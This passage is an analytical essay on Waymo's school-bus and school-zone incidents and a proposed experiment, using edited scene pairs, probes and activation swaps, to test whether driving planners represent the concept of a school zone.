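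We can't tell from the car's speed whether it had registered the school zone. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. At 17 mph before braking, the car was 8 mph below the limit, perhaps because of the school, because of the queue, or because it was still accelerating after the turn. It may also have obeyed the 15 mph limit up to the boundary. Speeding up from 15 to 17 mph at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared takes about 14 feet, and braking from 17 to 6 mph at 0.8 g takes about 11, so both would fit within the 40 feet. But the NTSB doesn't say how fast the car was going before the boundary.

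The braking is no more informative, because a car only has to detect something in its path to brake for a child, and it would do the same on a street with no school. The collision doesn't show that the network lacks the concept either, since a driver who fully understood what a school zone is could have hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV.

### Passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on a two-lane road without a median. Like a school speed limit, this duty is temporary and depends on more than the shape of the street. Flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm of the bus show when the duty applies, so a car facing the bus needs no memory of signs it passed earlier.

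In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six such cases in the city between May and 11 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one of the Austin cases, in which the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

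Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025. Its system has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which Waymo says include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for the bus would take precedence. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

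This explanation probably doesn't cover every case, because Waymo dates the behaviour from the August release but Atlanta's count of incidents goes back to May.

A later incident in Austin had another cause. On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

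### Incidents after the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's recall had fixed the problem and what caused the incidents that followed. Reuters reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car is cited only if someone catches it, and the period includes the summer holidays.

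The share of incidents that occurred after the fix doesn't show whether the fix helped. Suppose a fleet illegally passes ten buses a month for two months before the fix and five a month for six months after it. The monthly rate has halved, yet 30 of the 50 incidents came after the fix. Estimating the fix's effect would also require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

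The published incident counts are also incomplete. By late January, Blad reports, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's nine. At least 20 of these 32 seem to have happened before Waymo finished updating its software (Atlanta's first six and 14 of Austin's first 19). The other five of those 19 occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps its total confidential. Since NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the fix, it has presumably identified incidents beyond these 32.

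The numbers of vehicles differ too, partly because they refer to different things:

| Document | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's first school-bus inquiry, October 2025 | 2,000 (an estimate) |
| Waymo's recall report, December 2025 | 3,067 |
| NHTSA's Santa Monica inquiry, January 2026 | 3,067 (an estimate) |
| NHTSA's recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 |

The "over 3,000" in news reports about the recall is 3,067 rounded down. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895 as the number of cars that received the update, which conflicts with Waymo's recall report. The safest figures are 3,067 for the recall and 2,895 for the query. Waymo may have retired some of the other 172 cars in the meantime, but this is a guess.

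### Four failures that look the same

From the pavement, an observer sees only that a car passes a stopped school bus or fails to slow down in a school zone. At least four different failures could produce that behaviour:

| Failure | At a stopped school bus | In a school zone |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses the cue | A lorry hides the stop arm | Low sun washes out the beacon |
| It sees the cue but misclassifies it | It takes the school bus for a city bus | It takes the beacon for a roadworks lamp |
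| It classifies the cue correctly but applies the wrong rule | It treats a school bus like any stopped bus, which a car may overtake | It waits for children to appear in a state where the beacon alone is enough |
| It applies the right rule, but another goal outweighs the rule | It moves off to avoid blocking traffic | It keeps up with the cars around it |

Some philosophers, like Brandom, think that having a concept depends on drawing the right conclusions from it. On that view, a driver who speeds through a school zone comes close to lacking the concept only if she has the wrong rule about what to do there. A driver dazzled by the sun still knows what a school zone is, and so does one who recognises the beacon but speeds past because she is late. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers break school-bus laws about 42 million times a year, and almost all of them must know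 what a school bus is.

Waymo's account of the autumn incidents fits the case where another goal outweighs the rule, since the remedy changed which goal takes precedence. But the trigger was a mistaken prediction that the car was blocking someone, so none of the four types fits perfectly. The January incident involved a misclassification by a person. The car's question suggests that its classification was uncertain, although Waymo may have designed it to ask in such situations anyway. The two failures could look identical in footage from a camera on the bus, with the car stopping, waiting and then driving past.

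The same ambiguity exists on flooded roads. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross, but only slow down instead of stopping. In such a case the car has detected the flooding, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it applied the wrong rule or gave the right one too little weight.

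In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses and, separately, how the car or remote staff decide that the car may proceed. It also asked for video showing the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users. If the video didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add views of perception, planning or anything else that had influenced the decision.

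### Learned parts, maps and rules

A car with both Santa Monica limits in its map could obey them without having learned anything about schools, so it matters which parts of Waymo's system are learned.

Waymo's school-bus recall report describes features that make the car yield to priority vehicles and a method for predicting what other road users intend to do, but not which of these Waymo's engineers trained and which they wrote by hand. Engineers could put one goal above another by retraining a network, although it sounds more like a hand-written rule. Maps evidently play some part, since NHTSA asked how Waymo chooses which roads to map within an area. This is compatible with Chollet's description of Waymo's car as a hybrid, but it doesn't show where the car gets its information about school zones.

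The Verge Today quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicles, as saying the incidents have "all the hallmarks" of a change in architecture. She suspects many robotaxi companies are moving towards end-to-end learning. The August change to Waymo's prediction method could be part of such a move, but it could also be something much smaller.

### The case for judging conduct alone

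One could argue that none of this matters for safety, because a child's safety depends on whether the car avoids hitting them, not on whether it has the concept of a school zone. We license human drivers after watching them drive, without examining their brains. By this standard, Waymo's record is strong. NPR reports the company's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers, and says that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. If they are safer, keeping them off the road until someone can explain their networks' activations would lead to more injuries.

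We can also estimate an upper limit on the risk without a theory of how the driving network works. If a car fails with probability p at each encounter with a stopped school bus, independently of the others, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 encounters without a failure would be good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and 30,000 that it is below one in ten thousand. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so it could collect such evidence fairly quickly.

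Some remedies also work whatever the cause. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were carrying students. This would keep Waymo's cars from passing those buses, whether the problem is in the cars' cameras, their rules or the remote staff. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to.

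### Why the cause still matters

The weakness of this argument is that a driving record is evidence about particular software on a particular mix of streets. Waymo says that its system already had the features for yielding to priority vehicles, but that they led cars to pass school buses only after the prediction method changed. Even a perfect record up to August would therefore have given little warning of what happened in September. A statistical limit on the failure rate becomes less reliable with every update that might affect the behaviour.

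Knowing why the system failed also helps predict where it will fail next. If it missed the stop arm, it is likely to fail again when a lorry blocks the view. If it misclassifies buses, the danger is greatest with unusual buses. If it applies the wrong rule, it may fail at every bus in one state and at none in another, since state laws differ on roads with medians or four lanes. If the goal of not blocking traffic outweighs the rule, failures should be more common when vehicles are waiting behind the car.

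If only the car's conduct matters, engineers can reasonably test it in all these conditions. But they need some idea of the possible causes to know which conditions to test, and they need to know the actual cause to choose a repair. For example, giving the rule about stopped buses precedence wouldn't have helped on 12 January, because the car had already stopped and drove on only after a person gave the wrong answer.

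On ordinary school mornings, a car that slows only for children and a car that slows only where its map marks a school zone could both have no violations. A controlled test can distinguish them by varying the beacon, the presence of children and the map one at a time.

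## An experiment on school zones that could tell the views apart

The experiment would use matched pairs of inputs. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such pairs by editing real street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, either removing the pedestrian or making the scene look like night. They then compared the plans of six published driving models for the original and edited scenes. A laboratory could adapt this method to school zones by adding more kinds of pairs and recording the models' activations as well as their plans.

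### Does the network get enough information?

In the examples below, the ordinary limit is 35 mph, the school limit is 20 mph, and the car is doing 35 mph. As the car approaches the zone, the network may need only a legible view of the sign and about a second of video to catch the flashing beacon. Halfway through the zone, it also needs some record of the start sign or a map that marks the zone. To account for a school holiday, it needs the date or a visible notice. Only some of the tests could therefore be run on Gagvani and colleagues' planner and Alpamayo-R1.

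The laboratory can check whether the planner's inputs are sufficient by training a separate classifier to predict the road's legal status from everything the planner receives. If the classifier can't tell the paired inputs apart, the planner's failure to do so is no evidence that it lacks the concept. The laboratory can also train a copy of the planner on labelled school zones. If the copy learns to slow down at the right times on new streets, the inputs are sufficient and a planner with this design can learn the rule.

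In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested planners in a simulator on 29 kinds of traffic-sign scenario. Planners with no explicit access to the rules obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. Smirnova and colleagues then gave one of them, PlanT-2, the signs as inputs and a memory for the current sign and its posted value, and trained it on examples of correct driving. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. Because the inputs and the training changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed, but the original 5.9% was a poor guide to what PlanT-2 could learn. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that six camera-based planners also improved when they received explicit information about lights, signs and lane layout.

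### Four kinds of pairs

| Kind of pair | What differs within the pair | Should the planned speed differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | A school speed limit sign with a flashing beacon is present or absent | Yes |
| Status | The beacon is flashing or dark, or the car is before or after the end sign | Yes |
| New cue | A crossing guard, a foreign school sign or a temporary board is present or absent | Yes |
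| Decoy | A school sign on a lorry, a school sign facing another road, or a closed school is present or absent | No |

The two videos for the end-of-school-zone sign can finish with the same few seconds of road and hedge, and differ only in whether the car passed the sign earlier.

A crossing guard doesn't put a school limit in force, but when a lorry hides the beacon, a guard is good evidence that the beacon is flashing. The laboratory should therefore add the guard as a new cue on streets where the beacon is hidden. It also has to keep pictures of crossing guards out of the planner's training data, which is impossible with a finished model whose data are private. If the planner was trained on such pictures, the guard is new only to the readout that the researchers train on the planner's activations, and the planner may have learned the guard as a separate cue.

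A planner that has never learned to read can't interpret a temporary board, just as a driver who knows no Hindi can't read a notice in Hindi. A fairer test is to train it first on, say, twenty examples in which the board goes with a lower speed. If the planner has attached the board to an existing category, an end sign should cancel the board's effect too, although none of the twenty examples included one. If it has only learned to brake at the board, the end sign will make no difference.

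### Recordings and editors

The public recordings behind *GeoDrive-Bench* are a reasonable place to start. They come from six datasets: CoVLA for Japan, ONCE for China, nuScenes for Singapore, Waymo's for the United States, LingoQA for the United Kingdom and IDD for India. The benchmark's school-hours scenario should help to locate suitable streets, but the benchmark keeps only one frame from each short stretch of video, so the laboratory would have to get the earlier frames from the original recordings. It should also relabel the scenes, because when the developers checked their candidate questions, they found 11.0% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The most common cause was a misjudged traffic light or signal (42%), followed by a misidentified sign (18%), and signals and signs matter most in this experiment.

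The Waymo dataset that Gagvani and colleagues used collects rare situations, but its scene categories include construction and special vehicles, not schools. *X-Blocks* (2026), a classification of explanations for automated driving, has a school-zone label. That label covers reduced speed, crossing guards and school hours together, so it could help researchers find recordings but not sort them into pairs.

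The best recordings would show cars passing an unlit beacon at 35 mph outside school hours. An editor can then make the beacon appear lit. This reduces the copycat problem, because the driver hasn't already slowed down and the network has no earlier slowdown to copy. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists the driver's previous action, the car's own motion and the target point as inputs that learned planners use as shortcuts. All three should be the same in the original and edited recordings.

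Image editors can automate much of the editing, but they make mistakes. Gagvani and colleagues' system found a usable edit for 615 of 1,000 scenes. Only 46 of these edits added a stop sign, partly because the system proposed at most one edit per scene. At that rate, adding 200 school signs might require several thousand scenes. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that an edit can fail silently, for instance by leaving part of an object behind or changing the road. In that study, two people therefore checked every image to see whether the edit was complete, the rest of the scene was unchanged and the result looked realistic.

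Removing a sign from video is harder, because it has to disappear from every frame and every camera that shows it. Manalu and colleagues needed about eight or nine masks for each object they removed from the Alpamayo models' input. Five people rated three removal tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. But the four rating questions didn't cover whether the edit stayed steady from frame to frame, which would matter for a flashing beacon.

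Gagvani and colleagues also count an edit as a failure case if it is clearly visible but doesn't change the path. In this experiment, the laboratory must keep such pairs, because a planner's lack of response to a flashing beacon is a result. Discarding them would leave only the pairs in which the planner responded.

A simulator avoids the need to edit recordings. Smirnova and colleagues' simulator already places signs on real road layouts, including signs that end a restriction. But it leaves out rules that depend on the time, and it is designed for planners that receive a map-like list of objects instead of camera images. A laboratory would have to add beacons and a calendar, and would still need edited recordings to test a planner that uses camera images.

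### Four measurements

The first measurement is planned speed, because if the sign has no effect on the plan, the category can't be governing the driving. The plan has to be long enough to show the car slowing to the limit. At a gentle deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, braking from 35 to 20 mph takes about 4.5 seconds. A 2.5-second plan, the length Yang and colleagues compared, would only get down to about 27 mph.

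A null result is quite possible. Yang and colleagues looked at 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. With the pedestrian in view, the planner avoided them in only 15 cases (1.9%). A case counted as avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of distance from the pedestrian. Planners that react so little to a person in their path may not react measurably to a sign. The laboratory could then still test whether the activations represent the school zone, but not whether the representation affects the driving.

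The researchers then train a linear probe to detect school zones from the network's activations for one cue, such as a flashing beacon, and test it on different streets with the other cues. The probe should classify a street with a temporary board as a school zone, and a street where a lorry is carrying a school sign as an ordinary street. If it works just on new beacons, the result would show only that the network represents beacons.

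The third measurement copies the network's activation along the probe's direction from a street with the temporary board to the same street without it. If the direction represents the school limit, the planned speed should drop. Copying the activation from a crowded market street should not lower the planned speed, because that street has no school limit to transfer.

Last comes the combination with a school holiday. The sign in these scenes carries a plaque that limits it to school days, and the planner receives the date or sees a closure notice. The quantity of interest is

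(slowing for the sign on a school day) − (slowing for the sign on a holiday).

A planner that follows the rule slows by 15 mph on the school day and not at all on the holiday, a difference of 15 mph. If it slows by 15 mph on both days, the difference is 0, however well it recognises the sign and the holiday separately.

For models trained on text, the laboratory could borrow a format from Chembu and colleagues. In one prompt, they describe an imagined change, in which a parked truck drifts towards the centre line, and ask for both a yes-or-no answer and a path. The imagined change could instead be a school holiday. However, *GeoDrive-Bench* found that models given a traffic rule that didn't fit the scene tended to accept it without checking. A model might accept the words "it is a holiday" even as children arrive for lessons in front of it, so the visible notice is the better test.

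Each measurement needs its own control:

| Measurement | Control |
|---|---|
| Planned speed | A board of the same size with an unrelated message, and a change of lighting |
| Readout | A classifier that sees the scene with all the cues masked, and a probe on an untrained network |
| Swap | Random directions, and the same procedure on an untrained network |
| Holiday | The same change of date on a street without a school |

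The lighting control may be hard to pass. In all six of Yang and colleagues' planners, the night-style edit changed the plan more than removing the pedestrian did.

### What each view predicts

Each of the three views predicts how a particular planner will behave only when combined with a claim about what that planner has learned. The sceptic adds that the planner measures how similar a scene is to recorded ones. Those who take concepts to be geometric add that training has produced one direction for the school limit, which any suitable cue can activate. Those who expect networks to form their own categories add that the planner has the category "slow street with pedestrians". The predictions below assume that no pedestrians are present unless the test mentions people.

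| Test | Sceptic | Geometric concept | Own category | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sign, beacon or end sign | Right speed on familiar kinds of street | Right speed | No change | Sceptic and geometric, on familiar kinds of street |
| Temporary board or foreign sign | No change | Slows | No change | Sceptic and own category |
| Crossing guard, absent from training | Little change | Slows | Slows | Geometric and own category |
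| Decoy sign | Slows | No change | No change | Geometric and own category |
| Readout trained on beacons, tested on boards | Near chance | Well above chance | Near chance | Sceptic and own category |
| Swap from a street with a board | No change | Slows | No change | Sceptic and own category |
| School holiday, pedestrians present | Same speed as on a school day | Faster than on a school day | Same speed as on a school day | Sceptic and own category |

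On familiar kinds of street, each row of the table has two views that predict the same result, so no single test can separate all three, but two tests together can. If the planner slows for both a familiar beacon on an empty street and a temporary board, the results fit the geometric claim. If it slows only for the beacon, they fit the sceptic's view. If it slows for neither, they fit the view that the planner has its own category, which the crossing-guard test can confirm.

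The third view is the easiest to defend once the results are in, because some odd category will fit almost any pattern. Its supporters should therefore name the category before the test. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they used frames from Boston to settle on seven predictions, then tested them on frames from Singapore. Four predictions held and three failed. In one of the failures, the correlation was strong but in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

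### Two invented planners

The following results are invented. Each test uses one pair from each of 200 streets. The numbers show how often the plan was slower with the cue than without it. The last row instead shows how often the planner slowed less for the sign on a holiday than on a school day.

| Test | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar beacon, nobody on foot | 164 (82%) | 106 (53%) |
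| Temporary board, nobody on foot | 122 (61%) | 104 (52%) |
| Crossing guard | 112 (56%) | 170 (85%) |
| Decoy sign | 144 (72%) | 98 (49%) |
| Holiday, pedestrians present | 104 (52%) | 96 (48%) |

If a cue has no effect and the plan is equally likely to come out slower or faster, we expect 100 slower plans out of 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. Planner A made 122 slower plans with the temporary board, 22 more than expected, or about 3.1 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a count at least that high about once in 850 experiments.

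That makes the board's effect fairly certain but not large. Suppose the board slows the plan in a share q of the pairs, and the rest split evenly. Then q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.61, so q is 0.22, meaning the board slows the plan on roughly one street in five. The average slowing might be less than 1 mph out of the required 15. Planner A responds much more reliably to familiar beacons, but it also slows for decoys, and the holiday makes no detectable difference. Overall, its results fit the sceptic's claim best. Planner B responds clearly only to the crossing guard, as it would if it had the category "slow street with pedestrians".

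The calculation for the board also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs came from only 20 streets, ten from each, and results from the same street had a correlation of 0.3, the pairs would give only as much information as about 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent pairs. The same 61% would then be only 1.6 standard errors above chance.

The test also assumes that an edit that shouldn't matter would slow plans in 50% of pairs. In Yang and colleagues' study, the night-style edit made one planner's plans 37% faster and another's 8% slower, so such an edit can push plans consistently in one direction. If a board advertising a car wash slowed planner A in 58% of pairs, the school board's 61% would be only 0.9 standard errors higher.

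Finally, the researchers need to have chosen the test in advance. If they tried 40 boards that had no real effect and reported only the best result, the chance of that result being at least 122 would be almost 5%.

Even 200 independent pairs may be too few. An effect that shows up in 55% of pairs would be 1.4 standard errors above chance, and reaching three would take 900 pairs. Yang and colleagues estimated that 14 frames were enough to show that lighting had a larger effect than the pedestrian on every planner. But to show that a planner responded to danger at all, they would need between 57 and 1,326 frames, and for one planner the estimated response was too close to zero to give a useful number.

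### How the experiment could mislead

Editing an image may leave traces that affect the planner. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of Yang and colleagues' edited images. When they pasted similar patches onto empty road, the patches alone produced 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. Their detector was trained on everyday objects but not school signs, so a laboratory would need a different one. It could train a sign recogniser like the one in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), with school signs in its training data.

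Both adding and removing signs also helps separate the effect of the sign from the effect of editing the image. Suppose adding a sign to a bare street slows the planned speed by 6 mph, but removing a real sign raises it by 2 mph. If editing slows the plan by a mph in both cases and the sign slows it by s mph, then s + a = 6 and s − a = 2. The sign therefore accounts for 4 mph of the 6 mph slowdown, and the editing for 2 mph.

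A general "be careful" feature could pass many of the tests. A planner that slows for anything unusual will slow for the sign, the crossing guard, the foreign sign and the temporary board, and a swap along this feature will slow it too. But it would slow just as much for a sofa on the verge, and it would fail the decoy and holiday tests. The design therefore needs tests in which the right response is to keep going. In Yang and colleagues' study, the planner SimLingo changed its plans more often than the other five planners combined, so a test that rewarded any reaction would have ranked it first. But it moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in only 13. SimLingo had learned to drive in a simulator, so real images may have confused it.

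The measurements described so far also evaluate one plan at a time, while a real car replans constantly and its driving changes the inputs to later plans. This can make a planner look better or worse than it is. Every plan might start braking one second ahead, but if a new plan replaces it a tenth of a second later, the car never brakes. Another planner might slow by only 1 mph in each plan but reach 20 mph after a few seconds of replanning. The laboratory therefore has to let the planner drive. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* describes two suitable settings, Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, and HUGSIM, which reconstructs real drives photorealistically. The scoring should follow Smirnova and colleagues in requiring the car to reach its destination as well as obey the sign, because otherwise a car that stopped permanently at the first school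 would get a full score.

### Whether a concept requires reasons

Suppose a planner passes all the tests, including the ones where it drives, but outputs only a path. Räz ties having a concept to abilities and doesn't require mental states or consciousness. On this account, there is a strong case that the planner has the concept, because it extends the category to new cues and draws the right conclusion about holidays. On Brandom's account, the planner still lacks the concept, because it can't give reasons or ask for them.

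Adding a text output to the planner wouldn't settle whether it has the concept of a school zone. The laboratory could measure whether the planner's stated reasons affect its path, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models. They also discuss an experiment by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that models could still plan well without it. But this doesn't tell us whether having a concept requires driving well or giving reasons. Someone who agrees with Räz and someone who agrees with Brandom could accept all the experiment's results and still disagree about whether the planner without text output has the concept.
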